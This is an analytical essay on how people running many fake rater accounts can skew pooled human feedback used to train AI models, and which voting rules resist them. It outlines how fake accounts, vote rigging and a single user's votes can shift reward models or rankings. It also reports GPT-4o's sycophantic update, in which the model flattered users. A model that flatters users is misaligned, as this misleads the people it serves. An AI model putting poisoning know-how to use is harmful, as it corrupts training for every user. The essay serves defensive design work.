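# Sybil-proof pooling of pseudonymous human feedback for AI training, and what it costs in fairness

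## How AI training pools feedback and how one person can pose as many

Developers train AI language models partly on human judgement. People compare or rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like the ones they preferred. One person's taste is a poor guide to what millions of users want, so developers collect judgements from many raters and combine them. A pooling rule is any procedure that turns many raters' feedback into a single outcome, whether that is a vote result, a model that scores answers or a finished AI system.

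AI developers rarely meet their raters, who give feedback through accounts that may show little more than a name. If one person opens ten accounts, a pooling rule that weights all accounts equally counts that person ten times. Computer scientists call the extra accounts Sybils, and a pooling rule is Sybil-proof if no rater can ever gain by using them, whatever they report. A rule that ignores all feedback is Sybil-proof, but it is also unresponsive. More generally, protecting against extra accounts tends to sacrifice some of the responsiveness and equal treatment that make pooling attractive.

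### From one choice to a trained model

Developers usually train language models on people's preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. The developer first trains a language model that can follow a user's question, then collects human preferences and fits a reward model to them, and finally optimises the language model against the reward model's scores.

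Suppose a user asks how to get a wine stain out of a tablecloth. The language model writes two answers, A and B, and a rater picks A. The developer stores the question, both answers and the choice, and repeats this with many questions and many raters. The reward model is a second neural network that takes a question and an answer and returns one number, the reward. No rater ever supplied such a number, so the developer has to infer it from the choices. The standard way to do this is the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians devised for paired comparisons long before anyone trained a chatbot:

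P(A beats B) = exp(r(x, A)) / (exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B)))

Here x is the question, r(x, A) is the reward for answer A, and r(x, B) is the reward for answer B. The exponential function exp turns any reward, positive or negative, into a positive "strength". P(A beats B) is the probability that a rater who sees both answers prefers A, and it equals A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. This probability depends only on the gap between the rewards. It is one half when the rewards are equal, about 73 percent when A's reward is higher by 1, and about 88 percent when it is higher by 2.

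The developer fits the reward model by adjusting the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula, which means minimising the sum of −log P(chosen answer beats rejected answer) over all comparisons. If 75 of 100 raters who saw the same two answers chose A, the best-fitting gap between the answers' scores is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1, because the formula then gives A exactly a 75 percent chance of being chosen. In practice the same pair of answers seldom comes up twice, so the network has to generalise from similar pairs.

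In the last step, the language model, called the policy at this stage, writes new answers. The reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of answers that score well. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) gives the objective as the expected reward plus a regularising term, such as a penalty for drifting too far from the model's earlier behaviour.

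In their notation for the first step, Casper and colleagues attribute the feedback to a single human, H, whose desires fit one reward function, and treat the rest as random noise. They warn that their framework departs from reality in several ways. The Bradley–Terry formula makes the same simplification, with symbols for the question, the answers and the rewards but none for the rater. A hundred comparisons from one person with many accounts therefore enter the sum in the same way as a hundred comparisons from a hundred people, and each comparison moves the fitted reward.

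RLHF is now only one of the ways a model is trained after its initial training. Lambert places it beside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program can check whether an answer is right. Training still relies on human preferences for what no program can check, such as style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. Some newer methods train the policy directly on these preferences, without a separate reward model, but they still pool feedback.

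### Who supplies the judgements

Of the people who give feedback, developers know contracted annotators best, at least on paper. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says the company partners with "data work platforms" to engage workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). According to AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, an undercover investigation of the trade in worker accounts, applicants to Outlier, which belongs to the data company Scale AI, submit a name, an address and a phone number, provide identity and tax documents, and set up payment.

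Ordinary users who press a thumbs-up or a heart are much harder to identify. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot on feedback from both annotators and users. Expert annotators compared pairs of answers, and the researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model for helpfulness to their choices. A separate reward model predicted whether a user would give an answer a "Love" reaction, shown as a heart. Users give hearts to roughly 0.1 percent of messages, so the researchers raised the share of answers with hearts to 10 percent in a training set of one million examples. In a live test, the version that put the most weight on hearts received 28 percent more of them than the baseline but scored lower on helpfulness and safety.

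Han and colleagues call user feedback sparse and occasionally adversarial. They tried to filter out reactions that penalised proper refusals, but saw only marginal improvement. They left adversarial examples in the data and relied on a separate safety reward to offset them. That may be a reasonable defence against unsafe answers, but it does little about a person who wants something harmless and unrepresentative. Because so few people react at all, there are few other reactions to outweigh those of someone who reacts constantly from several accounts.

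OpenAI similarly added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a further reward signal in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The updated model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and the company began withdrawing it three days after the release. OpenAI attributed this behavior to several modifications that together weakened its primary reward signal, and said user feedback had likely amplified the problem. The episode did not require fake accounts, but it shows that clicks from largely unknown people can reach the reward of a widely used model and change how it behaves.

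How much a developer knows about these people also depends on what data it keeps. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, a help page for consumer accounts, says that the company may train models on thumbs feedback and that it separates the feedback from the user ID, such as an email address, before using it. This protects privacy, but unless some substitute label survives, nobody who later works with the data can tell whether fifty ratings came from fifty accounts or one. Any limit on ratings per account would have to come before the separation.

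The third source is public consultation. OpenAI uses the term collective alignment for asking the public, and not only hired staff, how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), the company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, who each ranked four candidate answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts. Researchers compared the rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of intended model behavior. The company adopted some of the changes that the disagreements suggested, so the feedback reached the model through an internal review and a revised document.

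The organiser of this kind of consultation recruits the participants, and so has some control over who enters and can collect details such as age and education. If anybody could join through a link, the organiser would know as little about the participants as a developer knows about the users who leave thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These consultations are also small enough for a few extra accounts to matter. Ten extra accounts make up about one percent of a pool of a thousand people, but would have little effect among the users of a large chatbot unless they were extraordinarily active.

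### Extra pay and extra influence

People pose as several raters for two quite different reasons, and the data suffer differently.

The first motive is money. Annotation platforms pay according to the country in which a worker registers, so an account from Spain or Canada is worth more than one from Kenya or India. AlgorithmWatch found Facebook and WhatsApp groups where people trade such accounts. One dealer said he obtained ten false accounts a day, and a self-described coordinator of a team in Kenya complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his. These figures are weak evidence of scale, because they come from people in a shady business, and one seller whom the reporters paid never delivered an account. There is better evidence of how the trade works. A dealer tried to open an account with a reporter's Spanish phone number and needed a photo ID from the reporter. Several workers also described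 reaching the platforms through residential proxies, which make a connection appear to come from a private home in another country.

Someone who runs several annotator accounts for pay has no stake in which answer wins and wants only to get as much work accepted as possible. Casper and colleagues point out that paying annotators per example already tempts them to cut corners, and that some knowledge workers hand their tasks to chatbots. Extra accounts increase the temptation and also weaken a common safeguard. If a developer sends the same comparison to three annotators and trusts the answer when they agree, one person behind all three accounts will give the same answer three times. The developer ends up with fewer independent opinions than it paid for. It also has false information about where they came from, since a pool that was supposed to represent Italy may represent one freelancer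 in Nairobi.

The other motive is influence. A person who cares which answer wins chooses reports for their effect. These reports push the result in one direction, usually on a few questions, and don't average out as careless ones might. Casper and colleagues listed malicious evaluators among the open problems in 2023 and thought it unclear how feasible such attacks were. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) has since shown, in experiments with small open models, that one ordinary user's up and down votes can change a feedback-trained model for everyone.

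Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare the answers of two AI models and vote, and the votes produce a public ranking. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found, in a simulation using about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models, that a few hundred new votes, cast strategically, could raise a model's position. A ranking differs from a reward model, though both are typically fitted to paired comparisons. Still, the small number of votes needed suggests that a large pool offers less protection than its size implies.

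A developer can discourage the first group by withholding pay, but this doesn't deter the second, because people who want influence will work for free and may even spend money on accounts. Some people with no bad intentions are also counted twice, because they keep one account for work and another for home and give honest thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from both.

### Why a developer cannot simply test for distinct people

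The obvious remedy is to check that every account belongs to a different person. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) examined a version of this problem in peer-to-peer computer networks and reached a discouraging answer. In such a network, a computer might store copies of a file on several unfamiliar computers so that no single failure destroys it. If those computers are really one machine using several names, a single failure can destroy all the copies. Douceur called the real participants "entities" and the names they use "identities". For AI feedback, we can treat people as entities, accounts as identities, and the developer as the "local entity" that has to decide which identities to accept.

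Such a developer can learn about newcomers from a trusted agency, its own tests, or accounts it has already accepted. Douceur set the agency aside and asked how well the other two sources would work.

Two newcomers can prove directly to a developer that they are distinct only by doing something that one of them could not do alone. The developer might demand replies within a short interval, which strains a single connection, or require each account to store a large block of random data and produce excerpts on request. It might also have each account solve a computational puzzle by finding an input that, combined with a given random number and run through a scrambling function called a hash, yields a binary output ending in a set number of zeros. Each additional zero doubles the expected work, while checking a solution remains easy.

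All these tests measure resources, which differ from person to person, so the developer has to make the test easy enough for the weakest honest participant to pass. An attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can then pass as ρ identities, rounded down (Douceur's first lemma). If the weakest participant has an old phone, for example, someone with ten and a half times its computing power can pose as ten phone owners. The tests can, at least in theory, limit the attacker to that number, so they work fairly well where everybody's resources are nearly equal.

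These tests also work only if everybody takes them at once. According to the second lemma, a developer that tests accounts at different times places no limit on the number of false ones, because an attacker can pass the test for one account and then use the same computer for the next. Requiring accounts to store data partly solves this, since the developer can keep asking for new excerpts, but honest participants would have to give up most of their storage for as long as they took part. People open accounts on a chatbot or an annotation platform one by one over years, so the second lemma applies to them.

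Suppose the developer lets accepted accounts vouch for new ones and admits any newcomer with q vouchers. The third lemma gives two conditions, either of which is enough to break this scheme. The first is that there are at least q attackers. Each gets one account accepted in the ordinary way, and together they vouch for as many fake accounts as they like. The second is that the attackers' joint resources equal those of q participants with the minimum resources, plus one more such participant for each attacker to cover what rounding down takes away. The attackers can then pass the direct tests under q names and use those names to vouch for the rest. If q is 5, one person with six times the minimum resources can do this.

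Vouching is also weaker when the honest participants test newcomers at different times. By the fourth lemma, even the weakest attacker can then obtain one identity for every q honest participants, rounded down. The attacker splits the honest participants into groups of at least q, enough to vouch for one identity, and appears to each group under a different name, reusing the same computer each time. With 1,000 honest participants and q at 10, the attacker gets 100 names. Douceur adds that if a system can tolerate some fraction of false identities and each attacker can present g of them, it can tolerate only that fraction divided by g of dishonest participants. For example, a system that tolerates 20 percent false accounts tolerates only 2 percent dishonest people if each holds ten false accounts.

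That leaves a certifying authority, a trusted body that vouches for one identity per participant. The authority can be implicit. Douceur noted that a system which identifies participants by their internet addresses relies on whoever assigns those addresses, perhaps without its designers noticing, and that an unrelated change in how addresses are assigned can undo its security. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) lists Chatbot Arena's safeguards, which include a limit on votes per internet address, bot protection and detection of malicious users. A trade in residential proxies weakens the address limit. An identity document ties an account more firmly to a real person, but account sellers supply accounts verified with one person's genuine document for someone else to use for rating. Proof-of-personhood schemes, which try to establish that each account belongs to a different human being, have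 the same weakness, because the person using the account may not be the one who holds the credential.

Douceur's result is about telling identities apart, not about how to combine what they report. His lemmas assume that attackers do whatever they can, without considering whether they would profit from it. A developer who can't count people may therefore still be able to choose a pooling rule under which extra accounts bring their owner no advantage. The lemmas also concern proof, so they don't rule out weaker evidence in the feedback itself. Forty accounts that always agree are a clue that one person may be behind them, but not proof, since strangers may share a taste.

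### Hidden people, visible accounts

A simple model describes all this. The developer sees a set of accounts, each with a report, but not the people behind them, who each have their own preferences. Every account belongs to one person, and the developer does not know which. An honest rater uses one account and reports a true preference, while others may use several accounts and report anything. If 7 people hold 9 accounts between them, 2 of the accounts are Sybils, and the Sybil share, the fraction of all accounts that are Sybils, is two ninths. Real arrangements can be messier. A whole team may work through one purchased account, and if feedback has no account labels, the developer cannot even tell which reports came from the same account.

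Suppose five of nine accounts prefer answer A and four prefer answer B. If each account belongs to a different person, most people prefer A. If one person holds three of the accounts that prefer A and six other people hold one account each, only three people prefer A and four prefer B. The developer receives the same nine reports in both cases, so a pooling rule that uses only the reports has to treat both cases alike.

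## Fairness properties for raters and the definition of Sybil-proofness

Suppose three people, each with one account, compare two answers to the question about the wine stain. Ana prefers answer A, and Ben and Chloe prefer answer B. The developer has to decide which answer to train the model towards, and B seems the obvious choice. Voting theorists have split the reasons for that judgement into separate properties, which is useful here because extra accounts undermine some of them but not others.

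N is the set of accounts that send feedback, P_i is account i's reported ranking of the answers, and P_N is the collection of all these rankings. A pooling rule f turns P_N into an outcome f(P_N), which is either one answer or, after a tie, a fair coin toss between the tied answers. The expression x R_i y means that the rater behind account i likes outcome x at least as much as outcome y.

The set N must be able to grow, since each Sybil adds a member to it. Much of voting theory keeps N fixed. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, a rule applies to one fixed group, so majority rule among two people is a different mathematical object from majority rule among three. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) instead defines a single rule that covers every possible set of voters, so we can analyze what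 happens when an account is added.

### Six properties and three raters

Anonymity means that the outcome does not change when the same ballots arrive under different account names, so f(σ(P_N)) = f(P_N) for every renaming σ of the accounts. If Ana, who voted for A, swapped ballots with Ben, who voted for B, the developer would still have one vote for A and two for B, and would have to reach the same result. A rule that always follows the most senior annotator breaks anonymity.

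Neutrality applies the same idea to the answers. If γ swaps A and B in every report, the outcome must swap too: f(γ(P_N)) = γ(f(P_N)). So if B wins when Ben and Chloe prefer it, A must win when all three raters reverse their preferences. A rule that keeps the model's current behaviour unless two thirds of raters want a change is not neutral, because it favours the current behaviour. Favouring a default can be reasonable, as when juries presume innocence, and a developer might want a similar presumption in favour of refusing dangerous requests.

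Majority responsiveness requires that, between two alternatives, the one that more people prefer wins, which here is B. Pareto efficiency is much weaker. It requires only that f(P_N) is never y if every rater prefers some other alternative x to y. It allows either A or B to win, because the raters disagree about them. If there were a third answer, C, which recommended a bleach that dissolves the tablecloth, and all three raters put it last, Pareto efficiency would rule out C and still allow A to win.

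Participation requires that no rater does better by staying away than by giving truthful feedback once. Formally, f(P_N) R_i f(P_N∖{i}), where N∖{i} is the set of accounts without i. Under majority rule, Ana loses whether she votes or not, so voting does her no harm. *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008) mentions in a footnote a rule that fails participation, which chooses A if the total number of votes is odd and B if it is even. If Ben prefers B and is one of three voters, A wins, but B would have won if he had not voted.

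A rule is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting a preference under a single account. Formally, f(P_N) R_i f(P′_i, P_N∖{i}) for any false report P′_i. Majority rule between two answers is strategyproof because a vote for the answer you like less can only help that answer. Averaging numerical ratings is not strategyproof. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) gives the example of a rater who thinks a product deserves a 7 and sees that earlier ratings average 6. If there are three earlier ratings, an honest 7 raises the average only to 6.25, while a 10 raises it to exactly 7.

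### May's theorem, and how Ana gets round it

May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that for two alternatives, majority rule is the only rule that accepts every possible combination of votes and is anonymous, neutral and positively responsive. Positive responsiveness means that if A wins or ties, and somebody then switches from B to A, A must win outright.

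The three-rater case shows why the theorem holds. Anonymity means that only the numbers of votes matter, so we can write the count as 1–2, with A's votes first. Suppose A wins or ties at 1–2. If one B supporter switches, the count becomes 2–1, and A must win outright by positive responsiveness. But 2–1 is 1–2 with the answers swapped, so B must win or tie there by neutrality. This is a contradiction, so B wins at 1–2. A similar argument works for any number of raters. When the votes are equal, swapping the answers leaves the count unchanged, so neutrality requires a tie. If one rater then switches, the answer they switch to wins by positive responsiveness.

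The theorem works only if ties are possible. *Positively responsive collective choice rules and majority rule* (Horan, Osborne and Sanver, 2019) points out that if two people disagree about two answers, any rule that names a single winner has to favour one of the people or one of the answers. The paper also shows that the theorem does not carry over directly to three or more answers, where many rules meet all three conditions, including rules that give each answer points according to its rank. To single out one rule, the paper adds a requirement that removing answers that were not chosen must not affect the choice. The only rule left picks the answer that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote, and it applies only where such an answer exists.

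May's theorem is a strong argument for majority rule, provided each vote comes from a different person. Suppose Ana is the only one who prefers A, and two others prefer B. She can open a second account to turn 1–2 into a 2–2 tie, and a third to win 3–2. Conitzer and Yokoo use the same numbers. In general, a lone supporter of A needs m + 1 accounts to beat m supporters of B.

Ana has broken none of May's conditions. The rule is anonymous, neutral and positively responsive with three votes and with five. The theorem singles out majority rule for each number of votes separately. It does not constrain how the result with five accounts should relate to the result with three, so that requires a separate property.

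### Two strengths of protection

The weaker version is proofness against duplicate votes, which means that no rater gains by repeating the same ballot under extra accounts. Take any set of accounts N, a rater i who reports truthfully under one of them, and any set N′ of new accounts. The requirement is

f(P_N) R_i f(P_N∪N′) whenever every account in N′ reports the same ranking as i.

Full Sybil-proofness keeps the inequality and drops the condition:

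f(P_N) R_i f(P_N∪N′) whatever the accounts in N′ report.

The term "false-name-proof" has two meanings in the literature. Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, and most other researchers use it for the full property, while Bonifacio and Fioravanti use it for the weaker one and call the full property "strong". They concentrate on duplicate votes because a voter can cast them without thought, by refreshing a webpage and clicking the same option again.

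A rule that considers only which ballots occur, not how often, always passes the weaker test. Suppose the raters now rank all three answers, and the developer counts each distinct ranking once. The answer that comes first in the most distinct rankings wins. Ana reports A, B, C in that order, and Ben and Chloe both report B, A, C. A and B each come first in one distinct ranking, so the developer tosses a coin. Ana can send the same ranking a hundred more times without any effect. But if she opens one more account and swaps the two answers she doesn't want, reporting A, C, B, then A comes first in two distinct rankings and wins.

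With only two answers, the two strengths are equivalent for any rule that also satisfies participation. The only ballot that differs from Ana's is then a vote for B, and participation means that an additional vote for B can never help A. AI feedback is rarely this simple. If a ballot consists of scores for fifty answers, Ana can change one score slightly in each account and never send the same ballot twice, so protection against exact duplicates alone gives a developer little security.

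Both definitions are also strict in requiring the inequality to hold for every possible set of reports from everyone else. Wagman and Conitzer note that a weaker definition could require only that extra accounts do not benefit a rater on average, given what the rater believes about the others. This would be much easier to satisfy in a pool of a million accounts, where one more vote almost never changes a majority result. The advantage of the strict version is that the developer does not need to know what raters believe.

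The formula for full Sybil-proofness does not specify who owns the accounts in N′, so it also restricts how a rule can respond to honest raters. If two honest strangers who prefer A join the pool, the developer sees exactly what it would have seen if Ana had opened two more accounts. Since Ana must not gain from her own extra accounts, she must not gain from the strangers' arrival either. Economists call this property population monotonicity, which means that nobody already present ever becomes better off because others join. Bu (2013), in *Unfolding the mystery of false-name-proofness*, proved that if raters are never indifferent between alternatives, full Sybil-proofness is equivalent to anonymity, strategyproofness and population monotonicity together. Population monotonicity is a severe restriction and causes most of the difficulty in finding good rules.

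### Lying, collusion and copying everybody

Strategyproofness does not protect against Sybils. Majority rule shows this for two answers, and a lottery shows it for more than two. In the lottery, the developer draws one account at random and adopts its favourite answer. A rater gains nothing by lying, because a report matters only when the developer draws it. But Ana can raise her chance of getting A from one third to three fifths by using three accounts instead of one.

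In the other direction, full Sybil-proofness does prevent Ana from gaining by lying under her only account, if the rule is also anonymous and satisfies participation. The formula for full Sybil-proofness doesn't cover this case directly, because it assumes that she tells the truth under at least one account. But suppose she sends her true ranking from one account and a false one from another. Full Sybil-proofness makes this no better for her than sending the true ranking alone, and participation makes it no worse than sending the false ranking alone. Sending the true ranking alone is therefore at least as good for her as sending the false one alone. Wagman and Conitzer reach the same conclusion for neutral rules with two alternatives.

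Collusion involves several real people who coordinate what they report. Majority rule between two answers resists it because no group of voters, each with one vote, can get a result they all prefer by changing their reports together. Even if Ben and Chloe plan together, their best plan is to vote for B. Colluders can also open extra accounts together and share the expense. Wagman and Conitzer define a stronger property, group false-name-proofness, to cover this. None of these properties covers persuasion. If Ana convinces Ben that A is the better answer, two people now prefer A, and a rule that follows their preferences is working as it should.

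Majority rule also gives the same result if every rater opens the same number of extra accounts and votes the same way from all of them, because the proportions don't change. If Ana, Ben and Chloe each open a second account, the count goes from 1–2 to 2–4, and B still wins. Ana's attack worked because only she added accounts. Surviving replication of the whole population is therefore a much weaker property than proofness against duplicate votes, though the two are easy to confuse.

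### Equal accounts and unequal people

Majority rule gives every account one vote, even when Ana holds three accounts. We can test whether it also treats every person equally by having two people swap opinions while keeping their accounts, and checking whether the result changes.

Suppose Ana has three accounts and prefers A, while Ben and Chloe have one each and prefer B. A wins 3–2. If Ana and Ben swap opinions, B wins 4–1. In both cases one person prefers A and two prefer B, so the result changes only because of which person holds which opinion. The rule still satisfies anonymity, because anonymity applies to accounts. It guarantees equal treatment of people only if everybody holds the same number of accounts, since swapping two people then amounts to renaming their accounts.

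Majority responsiveness also favors a different answer for accounts than for people, since most accounts prefer A and most people prefer B. Sybils undermine properties like this one that depend on counting, but they don't affect Pareto efficiency. If every person prefers B to C and reports honestly, every account also prefers B to C, however many accounts each person has. Neutrality is also unaffected, because it concerns how answers are treated.

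A developer who knew which accounts were Ana's could give each of them a third of a vote. Each person would then have one vote, and B would win 2–1. But the rule would no longer treat accounts equally, and it would need information about ownership that the reports don't contain. Without that information, the developer can guarantee only equal treatment of accounts, which doesn't ensure equal treatment of people. Reward-model training may not treat even accounts equally, because the standard fitting method gives equal weight to each comparison rather than to each account.

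### Who counts as one rater

All of this assumes that we can say what counts as one rater and which accounts belong to that rater, which is not always clear in practice.

Ben and Chloe are two people who agree about everything. By definition neither is a Sybil, and under majority rule their two votes outweigh Ana's. But their ballots look just like one person's duplicates, so a rule that is proof against duplicate votes will affect them too. Bonifacio and Fioravanti show that if the rule also satisfies participation, Chloe's honest vote has no effect once Ben has voted. When Chloe adds her identical ballot, proofness against duplicate votes requires that Ben not become better off, and participation requires that Chloe not become worse off. Since they have the same strict preferences, the outcome cannot change.

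A household that shares one account has the opposite problem. If four people share an account, there are no Sybils, but a rule that counts accounts gives the four of them a single vote. If they disagree, the account's reports may not reflect a consistent preference, and it becomes unclear what it would mean for "the rater" to gain. The definition assumes that every account belongs to exactly one person. If the four replace the shared account with separate ones, they have done nothing wrong, though they may look suspicious. Conitzer and Yokoo observe that many users often share a single internet address, so any limit on accounts per address has to be fairly generous.

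An employer who wants A might tell 500 staff, all of whom prefer B, to vote for A. If the staff log in and vote themselves, each person controls one account and there are no Sybils. If the employer collects their passwords and votes for them, one person controls all 500 accounts, and it seems right to call the borrowed ones Sybils, even though the ballots are identical in both cases. The definition depends on who controls an account, which the developer can't see.

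The distinction matters even under a fully Sybil-proof rule. One such rule is that B stands unless every account prefers A. A supporter of B can block A with one vote, so more votes add nothing, and a supporter of A gains nothing from extra accounts because they cannot remove anybody's objection. The employer, however, can remove objections by telling the staff to vote for A. B would stand if the staff voted honestly, but A wins if they obey and nobody else objects. Sybil-proofness doesn't prevent this because it compares the outcome with and without additional accounts, and the employer has instead changed what real people report. Strategyproofness helps only a little. It means that the staff gain nothing from the vote itself by lying, but they may still lie to keep their jobs, so a secret ballot would protect them better than any pooling rule.

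Suppose one person runs ten AI agents, each with its own account and its own instructions. One is told to rate answers like a strict editor, for example, and another like a nervous first-time cook. Proofness against duplicate votes doesn't cover this case, because the ballots differ, but full Sybil-proofness does, because nine of the ten accounts are Sybils whatever they report. If ten friends each instructed one agent, there would be ten raters and no Sybils, even if all the agents ran on the same computer. This way of counting assumes that the preferences that matter are those of the person giving the instructions, and that an agent has none of its own that deserve a vote.

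It also assumes that the person wants something from the result. A Sybil-proof rule does not deter someone who runs the ten agents only for the pay or out of curiosity.

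## Voting rules that stay Sybil-proof when accounts are free

Suppose accounts are free and the developer wants a pooling rule that gives nobody a reason to open a second account or to stay away. The rule then cannot depend on how many accounts support each answer. It can depend on whether anyone supports an answer at all, so it can follow the raters when they are unanimous. When they disagree, it has to use a coin toss or something the developer fixed in advance.

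### A repeated ballot changes nothing

The reason is a short lemma by Bonifacio and Fioravanti. It needs only participation and the weaker form of protection, proofness against duplicate votes. Take a set of accounts N and one account i in it, and let a new account i* send exactly the same ranking as i. Then the outcome stays the same:

f(P_N) = f(P_N∪{i*})

The proof is the argument about Ben and Chloe's identical ballots, written in symbols. Because the rule is proof against duplicate votes, f(P_N) R_i f(P_N∪{i*}), and by participation, f(P_N∪{i*}) R_i* f(P_N). The two rankings are identical and have no ties, so the two outcomes are the same.

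The argument also works when outcomes are lotteries, provided the inequalities hold for all utilities that fit the ranking. For every k, each lottery must then give the rater's top k answers at least as much total probability as the other does, so the two lotteries are identical.

Applying the lemma repeatedly leaves one copy of each ranking, so the outcome depends only on which rankings occur. Three answers can be ranked in six ways, and those six rankings can form 63 non-empty sets, so a pool of a million accounts falls into one of 63 cases. If all six rankings occur, as they probably would in a pool that large, another million accounts could not change the outcome.

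The rule is still anonymous, and the developer doesn't have to require this separately. We can move a ballot from one account name to another by adding a copy under the new name and then deleting the original. By the lemma, neither step changes the outcome. If two accounts swap names, we can first move their ballots to unused names and then to their final names.

Both assumptions are necessary. Suppose a developer adopts one well-known expert's favourite answer whenever that expert's account takes part, and otherwise keeps a default. This rule satisfies participation but not anonymity. It fails the duplicate test because, if the expert has no account, anyone can open one in the expert's name and repeat their own ballot there. Bonifacio and Fioravanti mention this risk for a platform such as X, where an impostor could take the name of an absent public figure.

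When accounts are free, a Sybil-proof rule cannot always follow the majority. A 99-to-1 vote for answer A and a 99-to-1 vote for answer B contain the same two distinct ballots, so the rule must give both the same outcome. Whichever answer wins is therefore the minority's choice in one of the two votes.

Neutrality also fails for any rule that always picks a single winner. Suppose all six rankings of A, B and C occur. Renaming the answers in every ballot only shuffles these rankings, so the outcome has to stay the same. But neutrality requires the winner to be renamed too, and no single answer stays the same under every renaming. Bonifacio and Fioravanti conclude that no deterministic rule can be neutral, satisfy participation and be proof against duplicate votes.

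Majority voting between two answers has a similar problem when the vote is tied, but an odd number of raters avoids it. Here an odd number doesn't help, because a 2–1 vote contains the same distinct ballots as a 1–1 vote, so every disagreement is in effect a tie.

### Two answers: a coin or a default

With two answers, A and B, we can list every remaining rule. If at least one account votes, there are three cases: all accounts vote for A, all vote for B, or they disagree. Let a, b and d be the probabilities that A wins in these cases, in that order. Participation requires that the first vote for A in a pool of B votes not reduce A's chances, so b ≤ d. It also requires that the first vote for B in a pool of A votes not increase A's chances, so d ≤ a.

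Any three probabilities with b ≤ d ≤ a give a fully Sybil-proof rule. Once Ana has voted for A, more votes for A make no difference, and voting for B from another account can only hurt her.

Pareto efficiency requires a to be 1 and b to be 0, so that a unanimous vote always succeeds. Neutrality requires d to be one half. The resulting rule adopts a unanimous choice and otherwise tosses a fair coin. Conitzer and Yokoo point out that if 100 people prefer A and one prefers B, A wins only 50 percent of the time. A's chances would be the same with a million supporters against that one opponent. In the 101-person vote, majority rule would satisfy 100 people, while the coin satisfies 50.5 on average.

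A developer who does not want to leave the result to chance must set each of the three probabilities to 0 or 1. That leaves four rules. The first always chooses A, and the second always chooses B. The third chooses B unless everyone votes for A, and the fourth chooses A unless everyone votes for B.

The rule that chooses B unless everyone votes for A can be described as making B a default that only a unanimous vote for A overturns, or as making A a default that a single vote for B overturns. The descriptions differ only if nobody votes. Under either description, B's supporters need only one account to win, while A's supporters need everyone to agree.

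This is the fully Sybil-proof veto from the employer and staff example, and it gives a single troll full power. Sybil-proofness guarantees only that extra accounts don't increase a person's influence. It doesn't limit how much influence one account has, and such a limit would have been more useful here.

The problem gets worse as the pool grows. If each participant independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of objecting to a good proposal, perhaps by clicking the wrong button, the proposal passes about 37 percent of the time with 1,000 participants and less than once in 20,000 times with 10,000. A veto may still make sense for a small panel deciding whether to relax a safety restriction, where wrongly keeping the restriction does little harm and wrongly relaxing it could do a lot. For thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the public, a veto would block almost every change.

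A lower threshold, such as two thirds, isn't Sybil-proof when accounts are free, because Ana can open enough of them to reach it. Supermajorities become useful only if something limits the share of fake accounts.

### Three or more answers and a single winner

Adding a third answer does not give the developer many more deterministic rules, at least if the rules must also protect against extra accounts with different ballots. This is because Bu proved that, when rankings have no ties, full Sybil-proofness is equivalent to anonymity, strategyproofness and population monotonicity together.

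The three properties are enough, even when rankings have ties. Suppose Ana sends false reports from several accounts. Replacing one of those reports with her true ranking cannot make her worse off, because the rule is strategyproof. Removing her other accounts cannot make her worse off either, because the rule is population monotonic. So she does at least as well by reporting truthfully from one account.

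A fully Sybil-proof rule must be strategyproof, which restricts the developer because the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem leaves very few strategyproof rules. The encyclopedia article *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem* states that a voting rule nobody can manipulate is dictatorial if it has at least three possible outcomes. A rule can ignore some of the alternatives on the ballot, so the theorem does not rule out a non-constant rule that only ever chooses between two of them. Bonifacio and Fioravanti therefore go slightly too far when they combine the two results and conclude that, with three or more alternatives, only constant rules are fully Sybil-proof.

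Suppose there are three answers, A, B and C, and the developer chooses B if every account ranks it above A, and A otherwise. Where Ana ranks C doesn't affect the result, so the rule is equivalent to the two-answer veto. It is anonymous, strategyproof, fully Sybil-proof and not constant. However, it is not Pareto efficient, because C loses even if everybody ranks it first.

A deterministic rule that is fully Sybil-proof and satisfies participation can have at most two possible outcomes. A third would require a dictator, which anonymity forbids in any pool of two or more accounts. The developer also cannot use one pair of answers for small pools and another for large ones. By the lemma, duplicating a ballot enlarges the pool without changing the outcome, so every outcome possible in a small pool is also possible in a larger one.

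With m answers, there are therefore m constant rules and, for each ordered pair of answers, one rule that selects the first unless everyone prefers the second. That makes m² rules. For three answers there are nine, none of which is Pareto efficient.

*False-Name-Proof Facility Location* (2019) contains a similar overstatement, that any false-name-proof rule must be randomised. The veto is false-name-proof without randomness. A developer needs a lottery only if the rule must also be neutral. Ignoring the feedback and always choosing the same answer would avoid the lottery, but it would not be neutral.

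The weaker protection allows many more rules. For example, the developer could list the answers in a fixed order of priority (A, B, C) and choose the highest one that is any rater's favourite. Duplicates have no effect, and joining can only help a rater, because it either leaves the winner unchanged or replaces it with the rater's favourite. The rule is Pareto efficient, since the winner is always somebody's favourite, and every answer can win.

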